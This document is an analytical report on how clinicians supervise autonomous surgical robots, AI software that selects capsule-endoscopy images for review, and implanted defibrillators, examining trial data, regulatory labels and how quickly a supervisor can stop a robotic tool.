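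ARTAS also shows how little a supervising surgeon may learn from a clearance document. Its manufacturer advertised artificial intelligence that learns new patterns, but Lee and colleagues found no mention of this in the FDA summary. They found the same mismatch for two other robots but did not investigate the reason, which could be marketing exaggeration or an omission from the summary. A surgeon can't tell which, and would want to know whether the robot will respond the same way next year.

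### Stitching the bowel of live pigs

Bowel is much harder for a robot to operate on than bone because it stretches and moves with every breath. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) stitches two cut ends of bowel together, an operation called anastomosis. Saeidi and colleagues designed it so that the surgeon approves a plan during the operation and another if the tissue moves.

The operator starts by asking for a plan. STAR tracks fluorescent markers on the bowel, waits for a pause in the breathing and generates two plans that space the stitches differently. It discards any plan in which the tool would collide with the tissue. The operator picks one, and the robot places a stitch, waits for an assistant to clear the loose thread, and pulls the stitch tight. The robot then scans the bowel again. If the tissue has moved by more than 3 mm, it prompts the operator to request a new plan. When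 a stitch misses, the operator shifts the tool slightly and repeats the stitch.

On artificial bowel, STAR placed 83% of its 118 stitches correctly at the first attempt. In four live pigs it placed 86 stitches, and the operator had to adjust the position by hand for 29 of them (34%). The share ranged from 4 of 24 stitches in one pig to 11 of 24 in another. The average adjustment was nearly 4 mm and the largest was just over 8 mm. For comparison, the planned spacing between stitches on artificial bowel was 3 mm.

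The robot depended on people much more in the live animals than the drop from 83% to 66% suggests. For safety, Saeidi and colleagues had the operator fine-tune the robot's starting position and approve each firing of the needle. They also reduced the number of plans available and slowed the robot down. Taken alone, the 83% featured prominently in the paper's introduction gives the wrong idea of how STAR performed in a living body.

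A surgeon stitching by hand did no better on this measure, repositioning the needle for 9 of 21 stitches in the one pig used for comparison. One pig is too few to show which is more accurate, but an adjustment doesn't necessarily mean the robot performed badly. Oversight differs because a surgeon stitching by hand can see and feel the needle going astray, while STAR's operator has to notice the robot's mistake.

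STAR's operator also had a poorer view than the robot, which planned from a three-dimensional reconstruction of the bowel while the operator supervised through a flat picture. Saeidi and colleagues considered the flat picture sufficient for supervision, and it may have been. But shallow stitches were one cause of corrections on artificial bowel, and depth is hard to judge from a flat picture.

The robot took 62 minutes on average, compared with 26 for the surgeon working by hand. Supervision took about ten of the 62 minutes, and planning took another eight or nine.

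After a week, the researchers tested the joins by raising the pressure inside them. Two of STAR's four joins held up to the test's limit of 1.2 psi, as did the hand-sewn one. The other two leaked at 0.23 and 0.12 psi. The join that leaked at 0.23 psi had needed the fewest corrections. Four pigs are far too few to read much into this, but needing few corrections didn't guarantee a good join.

### Eight gallbladders outside the body

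In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further and removed plan approval altogether. Their team included Axel Krieger, who had worked on STAR. In their system, two AI models control a da Vinci robot in place of a surgeon's hands.

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how the first model selects the robot's next step. Every three seconds, the model processes the five most recent frames from the camera inside the operating field. It outputs the next step in words, such as placing the second clip on the left tube, along with a corrective instruction, such as moving the right gripper away from the camera, and a flag that indicates whether to use the correction. The second model receives the correction if the flag is on and the next step if it is off. It turns the words and the live pictures into about two seconds of movement.

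Both models learned by imitation from recordings of people operating on more than 30 pig gallbladders. According to the project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), the operators also deliberately put the robot in bad positions, for instance by missing a grasp, and then demonstrated how to recover.

The researchers tested the robot on eight gallbladders it had not encountered before. Clipping and cutting the tubes that connect the gallbladder to the body took 17 steps, and the robot completed all of them on all eight. It corrected itself about six times per procedure on average, according to ZME Science's *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation With Zero Help From Humans*. The errors it recovered from included missing the gallbladder with the grasper, overshooting with the clip applier, and lining up a clip on both tubes instead of one.

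Kim and colleagues describe the system as working "fully autonomously without human intervention", which is true if intervention means correcting the robot. People still loaded the clips and swapped the clip applier for the cutter while the robot paused. ZME Science credits the robot with switching tools, but DeepLearning.AI's account, in which people switched them, is more specific and more likely to be right.

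Somebody has to fit the cutter before the robot can cut, so these pauses might be a useful time for a hospital to have a surgeon confirm that the clips are in the right place, while the robot is still. In the experiment, the pause was treated as a routine task for a nurse.

The robot did one stage of a gallbladder removal, on organs that didn't bleed or move with breathing. This is probably the experiment Jacobs mentioned. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that the robot also coped when the researchers changed its starting position or added a dye that looked like blood, and that one of their next aims is a complete operation. In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took about 41% longer. Eight successes are too few to establish a low failure rate, though they are a good result for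 a robot that had to recover from its own errors.

Unlike a bone mill, SRT-H gives its supervisor a readable statement of what it is about to do. If that statement names the wrong tube, a surgeon could object before the robot places the clip. But the instruction may change three seconds later, so the surgeon would have to read along attentively.

The robot's ability to correct itself helps the patient but makes it harder for the surgeon to decide when to intervene. If the clip applier is heading for both tubes, the surgeon can stop it at once or wait to see whether the robot corrects itself. If it usually does, a surgeon who always stops it will interrupt the operation about six times unnecessarily, and may soon learn to wait. The surgeon may then act too late when the robot fails to correct itself.

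The first model set the correction flag correctly 95% of the time and chose the right correction, out of 18 kinds, 70% of the time. It sets the flag 20 times a minute, so if the 95% held during an operation, it would set about one flag a minute wrongly. Most of these errors must have been harmless or short-lived, since the robot finished all eight procedures, but a supervisor watching the screen would have no easy way to tell which ones mattered.

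### Live rabbits and human eyes

Yee and colleagues reported in a September 2026 preprint that a robot removed the appendix from three of four live rabbits. Ten of the 13 authors list Rosota, a company in Seoul, as an affiliation, so independent replication would be welcome.

The researchers fitted sensors to a surgeon's ordinary handheld instruments and recorded 849 attempts at the procedure or a rehearsal of it on four other live rabbits. A model trained on these recordings then controlled two general-purpose robot arms. Software was meant to recognise the phase of the operation from the camera: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut, or cutting. It failed with the camera used in the live operations, so the surgeon selected each phase with a key.

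The robot made the movements but could not go from lifting to cutting until the surgeon pressed a key, which put a person back in the loop. Yee and colleagues say they don't claim full autonomy.

They also added several safeguards to the most dangerous step, cutting with an electric current. The model's request for current had to exceed a threshold and occur twice in a row. The jaws of the cutting instrument had to be closed and the system had to be armed. The operator also controlled an interlock, so the surgeon could withhold the current without having to stop a moving tool.

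In October 2025, Uday Devgan, an eye surgeon in Los Angeles, performed the first robot-assisted cataract surgeries on people, using a robot called Polaris to remove their clouded lenses. Ophthalmology Management's *Horizon Completes World’s First Robotics-Assisted Cataract Surgery* reports that the first operation took place in El Salvador and that the FDA has not approved the device. Polaris uses a camera and a scanner that images the layers of the eye in real time. Software identifies the tissues in these images to guide the robot's arms.

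In *A New Era in Cataract Surgery*, Guttman Krader reports that Devgan controlled the robot throughout five of ten cases and partly controlled, partly supervised it in the other five. Guttman Krader doesn't say which steps the robot performed under supervision, how long they lasted, or whether Devgan ever had to step in. The supervised part could therefore have been most of the operation or a few seconds of it.

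The account is also Devgan's own. He says there were no complications and that the patients' vision was excellent afterwards. He may be right, but he is not a neutral judge of his own operations. He told Guttman Krader that he is "100% certain" he will see an autonomous robot outperform the top 1% of cataract surgeons during his career. The university's reports aren't an independent check, since UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Research Leads to World’s First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery* (2025) describes the manufacturer, Horizon Surgical Systems, as a UCLA spin-off that licensed the technology.

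Devgan compares a surgical robot operating under supervision alone to a Tesla driving on autopilot while a person supervises. The comparison is apt because in both cases the person might not be able to take over in time.

### How far the tool travels before it stops

For a tool that has started moving in the wrong direction, simple arithmetic gives a first answer:

$$\text{distance} = \text{tool speed} \times (\text{noticing time} + \text{stopping time})$$

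Noticing time here runs from the moment the tool goes wrong until the surgeon presses the stop control. It includes seeing the error, recognising it as one and moving a hand or foot. Stopping time is how long the machine then takes to stop. If the tool travels farther during these two periods than the *tissue margin*, the gap between the tool and whatever it must not touch, the surgeon can limit the injury but not prevent it.

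Yee and colleagues measured how quickly their robot arms followed a command and found a pure delay of 0.085 seconds, followed by a gradual response with a time constant of 0.205 seconds. If an arm like this is moving steadily when it receives a stop command, it travels as far as it would have in 0.29 seconds at its original speed. An emergency brake could stop it in a shorter distance, so the 0.29-second figure is illustrative and does not apply to surgical robots in general.

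The other values in this example are assumptions. The margin is 2 mm, and the surgeon takes half a second, one second or two seconds to notice and react. The fastest of the three speeds, 50 mm per second, is the limit Yee and colleagues set in their controller.

| Tool speed | Noticing takes 0.5 s | Noticing takes 1 s | Noticing takes 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm per second | 0.8 mm | 1.3 mm | 2.3 mm |
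| 5 mm per second | 4.0 mm | 6.5 mm | 11.5 mm |
| 50 mm per second | 39.5 mm | 64.5 mm | 114.5 mm |

Only two of the nine combinations stay within the 2 mm margin, both at 1 mm per second. At 5 mm per second, the surgeon would have to press the control within about a tenth of a second of the error starting, which nobody can do reliably. At 50 mm per second, no reaction would be fast enough, because the arm would coast 14.5 mm even if the stop command came instantly. A surgeon who needs one second to react could protect the margin only at speeds up to about 1.5 mm per second.

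The calculation assumes the worst direction, in which the tool heads straight for the structure at constant speed. Real errors are often less severe, and an experienced surgeon may anticipate one. But a surgeon can also take much longer than two seconds to notice an error. If a bone mill is working from the wrong position for the bone, its movements look normal, and the surgeon may not suspect anything until the cavity is finished.

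In eye surgery, the relevant structures measure a few microns (thousandths of a millimetre), according to UCLA Health's *UCLA research leads to world’s first robotic-assisted cataract surgery*. If the tool were working a tenth of a millimetre from one of them and the other figures stayed the same, it would have to move slowly enough to take about 13 seconds per millimetre for the surgeon to stop it in time. A supervising surgeon probably can't protect such a structure by watching the robot and stopping it. The robot would have to protect the structure using its own scans, so the surgeon would be relying on the software they were there to check.

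A boundary removes the need for the surgeon to react in time, at least to errors that cross it. Requiring approval before a dangerous step works even better. STAR's needle wasn't being driven through tissue while the operator decided whether to approve firing it, so the operator could take ten seconds to decide at no risk to the bowel. The lock on the electric current in the rabbit operations gave the surgeon a similar opportunity to decide before the dangerous step.

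Slowing the robot down also helps, but STAR's cautious speed limits were part of why it took more than twice as long as the surgeon. Hospitals are unlikely to accept that forever. Suppose a manufacturer's update raises a tool's speed from 1.5 to 5 mm per second. The surgeon still has the same picture and stop button, and the instructions still call for continuous supervision. In the example above, however, the surgeon could no longer prevent the injury. Someone who had measured the two times could quickly work this out, but not someone who had only read the instructions.

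Distance between the surgeon and the patient adds delay, so the tool moves further before it stops. Devgan expects that some supervisors may sit thousands of miles away. If the picture takes a tenth of a second to reach the surgeon and the stop command takes another tenth to return, a tool moving at 5 mm per second travels an extra millimetre, which is half the margin in the example.

Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, consider remote supervision of stroke treatment, where a robot in a small hospital would steer a catheter through the arteries to a clot in the brain. They recommend that the robot propose a plan for each part of the procedure, that a clinician approve it, and that the robot pause if it detects a fault. They would also train local staff in how and when to intervene. They want to automate the hardest parts first,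 above all the steering, since local staff can manage the easy ones. That makes sense as a way to treat more patients, but it means that local staff could stop the robot partway to the brain and would then need the distant specialist to get the catheter the rest of the way.

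## Swallowed cameras whose pictures software selects

Capsule videos are so long that software increasingly chooses which images the doctor sees. The doctor reads the video after the recording ends and can stop at any image to look again, but can't find a lesion in an image the software has left out.

### From swallowing to report

Doctors use capsules mainly to examine the small bowel, several metres of gut that ordinary endoscopes have trouble reaching. The typical patient is anaemic and may be bleeding somewhere, but endoscopes passed through the mouth and anus have found no cause.

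The patient fasts, often takes a laxative, and swallows the capsule. One common model, the PillCam SB3, is about 26 mm long, weighs 3 grams and takes two to six pictures a second (Miyazono, Umeno and colleagues, 2026, *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*). The gut's contractions push the capsule along while a recorder outside the body stores the pictures. One examination typically produces about eight hours of video and 50,000 images.

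*AI-assisted capsule endoscopy reading in suspected small bowel bleeding* (Spada, Piccirelli and colleagues, 2024) describes how an expert reads the images without software assistance. The reader marks where the capsule enters and leaves the small bowel, and plays the part in between at ten images a second, following European recommendations. Whenever something looks wrong, the reader captures the image. Afterwards the reader labels each finding by type, rough location and how likely it is to bleed, and grades how clean the bowel was.

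At that speed, 50,000 images would take 83 minutes to view, and a small lesion may be on screen for less than a second. In 21 of the 133 patients in this study, the capsule did not reach the colon while the recorder was running, so the camera may have missed the last part of the small bowel.

### Where the software comes in

The main example here is NaviCam ProScan, made by Ankon Technologies of Wuhan, which the FDA authorised in December 2023 through the De Novo route. According to the agency's decision summary, *De Novo Classification Request for NaviCam ProScan*, the software identifies the organ in each image and colours the video's timeline to match. It also searches the small bowel for lesions, draws a box around anything suspicious, and has an option to display only the marked images.

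ProScan searches for lesions only in images that it has assigned to the small bowel, so if it wrongly assigns an image to the stomach, it never checks that image for lesions. FDA considers the risk minimal and reports that the software recognised 99.26% of small-bowel images. But the table of individual images in the same summary shows that the software assigned 380 of 3,366 small-bowel images, or 11%, to another part of the tract. The two figures are based on different decision rules, and it is unclear from the summary which one matches the software in clinical use. Someone watching the full video could notice that the software had put the boundary in the wrong place, but they would have much less evidence of the mistake if they watched only the marked images.

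### A label with two answers

ProScan's indications for use make the clinician responsible for assessing the findings "through review of the entire video, as clinically appropriate". A clinic could reasonably take the last three words to mean that an experienced reader may skip the unmarked images when the case looks simple.

But the limitations, a page later, allow no exception: "The clinician should always carefully review the entire video." The device description also requires the clinician to assess the whole video independently.

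These statements are hard to reconcile with the product's purpose, which is to save reading time. A clinician who watched the marked images and then the entire video at the usual speed would spend longer than before. The boxes might still save some time if they helped the clinician move through the full video faster, but much less than the figures FDA cites as the main benefit.

A second product now has the same ambiguity. In March 2026 the FDA cleared Deep Capsule, from the Portuguese company DigestAID, as substantially equivalent to ProScan (FDA, 2026). Its summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Deep Capsule® (Deep Capsule US)* (2026), also contains "as clinically appropriate" in the indications and "always" in the limitations.

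### What the assisted readers in the ARTIC trial watched

The main evidence for ProScan is the ARTIC trial, which Spada and colleagues reported. According to the FDA, the trial's main result was that mean reading time fell from 33 minutes 42 seconds to 3 minutes 50 seconds. The FDA describes the assisted readers as "presented with the AI output" and free to overrule it, which leaves open whether they also watched the rest of the video.

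Spada and colleagues state that the human readers assessed only the images the software had selected. Switching on the software, ProScan, replaced the full video with a shortened one and hid the rest, which cut the average number of images from 28,810 to 1,199. Assisted readers spent an average of six minutes on each recording. To see all of it in that time, they would have had to watch 80 images a second.

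The time saving that supports the product came from a way of reading that the product's stated limitations rule out. The trial paper is explicit about this, but a hospital that relied on the FDA's summary could easily conclude that a doctor can review the entire video in four minutes.

### More patients found, mostly with lesser lesions

The trial involved 14 European centres and 22 readers, each of whom had read at least 500 capsule videos. A doctor at the patient's own centre read each video without assistance. A doctor elsewhere, who did not know the first result, then read it with ProScan. A board of five experts compared the readings and settled disagreements.

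The analysis covered lesions with an uncertain potential to bleed, called P1, and lesions with a high potential, called P2.

| What readers found | Board's total | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a P1 or P2 lesion | 105 | 83 | 98 |
| Patients with a P2 lesion | 65 | 55 | 58 |
| All P1 and P2 lesions | 364 | 236 | 320 |
| P2 lesions only | 123 | 98 | 108 |

Assisted readers did better on every row, in about a ninth of the time, even though the unassisted readers had the advantage of each patient's full clinical history.

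Of the 84 additional lesions that assisted readers found, 74 were P1, the less serious kind. P1 includes red spots, which Spada and colleagues say doctors now consider clinically irrelevant. The number of patients found to have the more serious P2 lesions differed by only three, too few to establish even that assisted reading was no worse.

The assisted readers also missed seven patients, all with P2 lesions. The software had marked the lesions in all seven, so the readers had the images on screen, with a box around the lesion, but didn't report it.

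This affects which extra check is worth adding. A second, unassisted reading of the full video caught all seven patients but took 34 minutes each time. A second doctor looking at the same marked images might have caught most of them in four minutes. ARTIC did not test that, but its misses suggest that a second reader would help more than a longer video.

### The board that decided what counted

The reference standard can miss lesions, because the board's 364 lesions are exactly those that at least one of the two readings found. If the software hid a lesion and the unassisted reader also overlooked it, it isn't in the count.

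This also inflates the software's reported sensitivity, the share of real lesions that it marked. Spada and colleagues put it at 99.5%, or 362 of 364. But 128 of those lesions were found only by assisted readers, who saw only images the software had selected, so none of the 128 could have counted as a miss. A fairer test uses only the 236 lesions that the unassisted readers found, of which the software marked 234, or 99.2%.

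The correction is small, which favors ProScan. It would matter more if the software and human readers tended to miss the same lesions, such as those partly covered by debris, because then neither reading would reveal the omission.

The FDA notes that all five board members were among the 22 readers. Some may therefore have judged videos they had already read. Spada and colleagues withheld the names of the original reader and centre from the board, but a doctor might still recognise an unusual case. AnX Robotica, which helped supply the system, also paid three of the five for serving on the board. The study received no specific grant, and its report discloses these payments.

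Neither group of readers reported a lesion in any patient whom the board considered free of them. This result is less impressive than it looks, because the board confirmed all 172 lesions that only one of the two readings had found. The board may have been right every time because the readers were that accurate, or it may have been inclined to accept whatever a colleague had seen.

### False alarms

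The doctors raised no false alarms, even though the software by itself produces many. In a separate bench test on 218 patients in China, ProScan flagged 127 of the 129 patients with lesions, but also 56 of the 89 without. Its *specificity*, the share of lesion-free patients it correctly left unflagged, was therefore 37%.

For single images, the specificity was 97.5%. The two figures are compatible because one false mark is enough to flag a patient. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false mark among 100 normal images would be

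$$1 - 0.9754^{100} \approx 0.92$$

Errors in neighbouring images are not really independent, but a full video contains thousands of images, so almost everyone will have some marks.

Doctors therefore contribute substantially. A doctor who sees a marked image can reject it, and FDA concludes from ARTIC that doctors can correctly rule out false positives. The trial did not record how many marks the doctors had to reject.

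Deep Capsule's results are a warning against assuming that doctors will always do this so well. Its study used 330 examinations, with no overlap between the 15 readers and the five adjudicators. The software flagged every examination. Assisted readers found 282 of 290 patients with lesions, compared with 221 for unassisted readers, but they also reported lesions in 35 of the 40 patients who had none, according to Innolitics. Unassisted readers did so in 30 of the 40. (One table in the summary gives 10, but the other totals fit only 30.)

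The unassisted readers did nearly as badly, so the software can't be the main explanation. The readers and the adjudicators probably disagreed about what counts as a lesion. If so, the absence of false positives in ARTIC depends heavily on who sat on its board. False positives can also harm patients, since a finding can lead to an invasive examination or to treatment for something that isn't causing the bleeding.

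### What a reader of marked images cannot see

The summary of Deep Capsule calls the doctor who makes the final diagnosis a "human in the loop". That is accurate only for the images the software marks, because a doctor who hasn't seen an image can't overrule the software for leaving it out.

The reader also loses information about what surrounded the marked images. If the software marks nothing for twenty minutes of video, the bowel may have been healthy, or bubbles and debris may have covered it. In a shortened video, both look like a jump from one marked image to the next. In ARTIC, assisted readers rated the bowel's overall cleanliness adequate about as often as unassisted readers did, but an overall grade doesn't reliably show whether a particular stretch was visible.

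A third loss concerns diseases that the software was not built or tested to find. ProScan searches for ten kinds of abnormality. ARTIC enrolled only patients with suspected bleeding, and most of their lesions were abnormal blood vessels. Spada and colleagues did not evaluate Crohn's disease, inherited polyps or suspected tumours, which can be harder to recognise. The 99.2% figure is therefore weak evidence about a patient whose bleeding comes from a tumour under the lining of the bowel.

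Detection software gives each suspicious area a confidence score and marks the area if the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold produces more false marks but fewer missed lesions. Miyazono and colleagues chose a low threshold for their software, SEE-AI, because they wanted doctors to review the marks and cared most about not missing lesions. When doctors look only at marked images, whoever sets the threshold also decides how much of the bowel no one examines.

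### Watching everything, with boxes

SEE-AI shows the effect of following the stricter wording of ProScan's label. Miyazono and colleagues had two experienced doctors read 249 videos from six Japanese hospitals. For each video, one doctor read it normally, and the other watched all of it with the software's boxes drawn on it. Assisted reading found 98.8% of 1,550 lesions, compared with 86.4% for normal reading. The average reading time fell 23%, from 17.9 to 13.7 minutes, compared with an 89% fall in ARTIC.

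The software drew about 1,470 boxes per video, and 63% of them did not correspond to a confirmed lesion. The doctors were still faster with the boxes than without them, perhaps because an experienced reader can dismiss most false marks at a glance.

The assisted readers could also see the images that the software had not marked, but they found no lesions that lacked a box. Perhaps almost none were left to find, or perhaps the boxes drew the readers' attention so strongly that they stopped searching elsewhere. The study can't show which explanation is right, but normal reading did find 18 lesions that the assisted readers had missed, often where bubbles or debris partly hid them. If the software left any of those unmarked, the assisted readers overlooked them even though the images were on screen.

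The rule that doctors must watch the entire video seems to be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. It took time and, in this study, added no findings. A clinic could check the software better by turning off the boxes for a random sample of videos, which ProScan allows with a button, and having someone read those videos from start to finish. These readings would also show whether an update had changed what the software misses.

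### A middle course, and a much shorter one

*AI-Assisted Double-Headed Capsule Endoscopy* (Mushtaq, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested the MiroCam, a capsule with a camera at each end, on 242 patients at two British centres. Nearly half had suspected Crohn's disease, so the study fills part of the gap that ARTIC left. The second camera adds many images, so even after software removed those it classed as unnecessary, an average of 15,400 remained out of about 96,700. Reading time fell from 38.1 to 18.3 minutes. Judged against two experts who read every video, unassisted readers missed the diagnosis in 19 of 128 patients and assisted readers missed it in 6.

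The abstract reports better specificity and slightly worse sensitivity for assisted reading, but the study's own counts don't support that. Unassisted readers missed 19 of 128 patients, a sensitivity of 85.2%, not the 96.5% in the abstract. The diagnostic rates imply a specificity of 96.5% for both methods. The abstract's sensitivity and specificity for unassisted reading seem to be swapped. With the figures corrected, assisted readers found more disease with no more false alarms.

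The design may favour assisted reading, though. The same group of doctors read the videos first without the software and then, weeks or months later, with it and in a different order. Some may have remembered a case, which would help the second reading.

TOP100, a PillCam function at the other extreme, picks the 100 images most likely to show a lesion. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-aided capsule endoscopy (TOP100)* (Giordano, Escapa and colleagues, 2023) examined it. Miyazono and colleagues report that, in that study, TOP100 cut reading time from 23 minutes to 1.9 and detected 88% of the serious (P2) lesions found by conventional reading. That may be useful for deciding which patient needs attention tonight, but missing about one in eight serious lesions is a lot for a final diagnosis.

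| Study | What assisted readers watched | Minutes unassisted | Minutes assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giordano and colleagues, TOP100 | 100 selected images | 23 | 1.9 |
| Spada and colleagues, ProScan | Marked images, about 1,200 | 33.7 | 3.8 |
| Mushtaq and colleagues, MiroCam | A reduced set, about 15,400 | 38.1 | 18.3 |
| Miyazono and colleagues, SEE-AI | The entire video, with boxes | 17.9 | 13.7 |

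The rows cover different capsules, patients and readers, so they are not a controlled comparison. Still, reading time fell most where readers saw the fewest images, so a hospital comparing products should ask which images the readers saw before it compares reading times.

That question can be hard to answer from published summaries. Innolitics' copy describes Deep Capsule's readers as reviewing both the software's report and the video. *Advances in Artificial Intelligence for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* describes a multicentre study with detection rates almost identical to those in Innolitics' copy (96.1% against 76.3%) and a mean reading time of 203 seconds. If the two accounts concern the same data, readers had an average of about 12,700 images to review in that time, or more than 60 a second, so they can hardly have reviewed the whole video in any ordinary sense.

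### What the studies have not measured

Finding more lesions helps patients only if it changes what happens to them. Spada and colleagues did not follow patients' outcomes or routinely confirm findings with an endoscope long enough to reach the small bowel. In the subtitle of *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Capsule Endoscopy for Obscure Small-Bowel Bleeding*, Al-Juhani, Alzaki and colleagues (2025) call the effect on patient-centred outcomes "unmeasured". A useful trial would record whether patients whose videos were read with the software's help bled less, needed fewer transfusions or got the right treatment sooner, and how many had unnecessary procedures.

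The readers in these trials were also unusually experienced. FDA warns that beginners may rely on ProScan more heavily than the experts in ARTIC did. *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training* describes an experiment in which a different program shortened trainees' reading time but did not help them find more erosions or ulcers. With or without it, they missed lesions larger than 5 mm that experts had found. Four minutes with marked images may be enough for someone who has read 500 videos but too little for someone who has read 20.

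The FDA has ordered Ankon to collect some of the missing evidence. The corrected order (FDA 2024) requires a study of doctors using ProScan "under anticipated conditions of use", compared with unassisted reading. The study must also report how the software performs before a doctor intervenes. Ankon must enrol all the patients within 24 months of the FDA approving the study plan. The FDA expected to approve the plan by mid-February 2025, which would put the enrolment deadline in early 2027.

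The study's value depends largely on how its readers use the software. Having them watch every video in full will produce clean evidence, but about a practice that may be rare. If clinics in practice read only the marked images, a realistic study would have to do the same, and would then test the habit that the label warns against.

### Professional guidance

Mushtaq and colleagues report that the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy supports developing assisted reading to save time and improve accuracy, and that an American task force supports software that augments the doctor's performance. Neither position, as they describe it, permits doctors to skip the unmarked images.

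Researchers take different approaches to the images the software doesn't select. Miyazono and colleagues say clinicians must keep reviewing the unmarked parts because the software still misses lesions. Mushtaq and colleagues tested a reduced set of images but want doctors to still be able to review every case manually. Spada and colleagues, whose readers saw only the selected images, encourage wider use of the technology and stress that the physician still makes the final decision.

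When expert readers assess patients with suspected bleeding, the trial evidence favours using the marked images over an ordinary unassisted reading. That would support openly dropping the full review for such patients, but not keeping it in the protocol while the schedule allows readers only four minutes.

### Steering the capsule

Everything so far concerns pictures the camera has already taken, but steering the capsule determines which pictures it takes. An ordinary capsule drifts, so the doctor gets pictures of whatever it happened to face.

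A magnetically guided capsule contains a small magnet, and the operator turns or pulls the capsule by moving another magnet outside the body. This is particularly useful in the stomach, which is wide enough that a drifting capsule can easily miss part of the wall. The operator chooses where the capsule goes and judges from the live picture whether it has filmed the whole stomach.

If software chose the movements instead, the operator would be on the loop. Reaction time would rarely be a problem, since the capsule has no blade and can wait while the operator thinks. Noticing an omission would be harder, because every picture on the screen could look normal even if the software had skipped a patch behind a fold. The operator would need a map of the area already covered and some reason to trust it.

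When ProScan leaves a lesion unmarked, a doctor can still find it in the full video, but if software steers the capsule so that it never faces the lesion, there is no image to review. To justify letting software steer, the manufacturer would therefore have to show that it recognises lesions well, how much of the stomach wall the capsule films, and how often operators notice the areas it misses.

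## Implants that act alone within limits set by a clinician

An implanted defibrillator has to act before anyone could approve the shock, whereas an operator steering a capsule can stop to think. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's main chambers quiver instead of pumping, and the patient usually loses consciousness within about fifteen seconds.

Other devices leave more time for each decision but make too many for clinicians to approve one by one. Automated insulin systems typically recalculate the dose every five minutes, or 288 times a day. A clinic with 500 patients on these systems would have to approve 144,000 doses a day.

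Clinicians mostly supervise these implants when the devices aren't acting, by choosing settings, responding to alerts, reviewing stored records and reprogramming them. An implant may sense and respond within seconds, but a clinician often takes months to review its performance and adjust it, and a poor setting can do harm throughout that time.

### From heartbeat to shock

A defibrillator has one or more wires in the heart that detect each beat. The cardiologist's choices affect almost every later step. The timings given here are typical but vary between models.

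| Step | What happens | Typical time | What the cardiologist sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The device measures the interval between beats | 0.3 seconds per beat at 200 beats a minute | How small a signal counts as a beat |
| Detection | It counts fast beats until there are enough of them, or until a timer runs out | 1 to 60 seconds | The heart rate and the delay |
| Discrimination | It tests whether the fast rhythm starts in the upper or lower chambers | During detection | Which tests to use, and up to what rate |
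| Pacing | It sends a short burst of small pulses, slightly faster than the heart, which can end some dangerous rhythms | 2 to 3 seconds | Whether to pace, and how many times |
| Charging | It builds up energy for a shock | About 10 seconds | The energy |
| Shock | It checks that the rhythm has persisted, then gives the shock | About a hundredth of a second | How many shocks to try |
| Recording | It stores the heart trace | Afterwards | Which events trigger an alert |

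The discrimination tests matter because a fast heartbeat can be harmless. Exercise speeds up the heart, and so does atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers that rarely needs an emergency shock. *Inappropriate therapy* is pacing or a shock for anything other than a dangerous rhythm from the lower chambers.

*Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* describes a case in which a device gave an inappropriate shock. The patient had previously had a dangerous rhythm at a fairly modest rate, so the clinician set the device to treat anything above about 162 beats a minute. The patient then developed atrial fibrillation fast enough to cross that limit. One test compared the timing of the upper and lower chambers of the heart and wrongly found them out of step. Another compared the shape of each beat with a stored normal beat and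 found too poor a match. Based on these results, the device shocked the patient for atrial fibrillation.

The clinician had a good reason for the low limit, and a higher one might have left the earlier rhythm untreated.

### Three sets of numbers: the MADIT-RIT trial

For years, cardiologists mostly favoured treating fast heart rhythms quickly. The MADIT-RIT trial, published in 2012, tested whether it was better to wait. It randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three ways of programming a defibrillator. All were receiving the device as a precaution because they were at risk of a dangerous heart rhythm.

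| Heart rate per minute | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 to 199 | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Don't treat | Treat after 60 seconds |
| 200 to 249 | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 12 seconds |
| 250 or more | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 2.5 seconds |

Over an average of 1.4 years, the risk of a first inappropriate therapy was 79% lower in the high-rate group than in the conventional group, and 76% lower in the delayed group. The risk of death from any cause was 55% lower in the high-rate group, though with a wide margin of error (15% to 76%). It was 44% lower in the delayed group, but that difference could be due to chance.

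The devices in every group could deliver the same treatments, and nobody supervised the individual treatments. The difference between the groups came from a few numbers that a clinician had entered. The trial didn't compare better settings with closer supervision, but a person watching could not have prevented a burst of pacing that began 2.5 seconds after the heart sped up.

The reason fewer patients died is less clear. The longer delays also reduced *appropriate* therapies without an increase in bad outcomes. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) takes this to mean that many slower dangerous rhythms stop by themselves. It raises the possibility that the pacing, and not only the painful shocks, was doing harm, but calls the results "hypothesis generating". *Mortality reduction in relation to implantable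 cardioverter defibrillator* (2014) still describes the cause as incompletely evaluated. The finding about inappropriate therapy is much firmer than the one about deaths.

Stuart reports in *AHA* that Boston Scientific, which makes defibrillators, funded the trial. She quotes an accompanying editorial by Bruce Wilkoff of the Cleveland Clinic, who advised doctors to wait until the device has detected the rhythm with certainty. He accepted that this would lead to "systematic underdetection of some important arrhythmias". A cardiologist who follows this advice decides in advance which kind of error the device will make more often.

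Other researchers have raised the limit further. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices treated only rates above 220 beats a minute. About 2% a year received inappropriate therapy. About 1.9% had symptoms from untreated rhythms between 170 and 220, and the investigators attributed no deaths to the programming. The registry had no comparison group, so it can't show that 220 is better than 200, but it suggests that the old limits were too low for patients like these.

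### Old numbers in working devices

Better limits help patients who already have implants only if someone reprograms their devices. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* points out that far more patients were living with defibrillators programmed before the trials than were receiving new ones each year.

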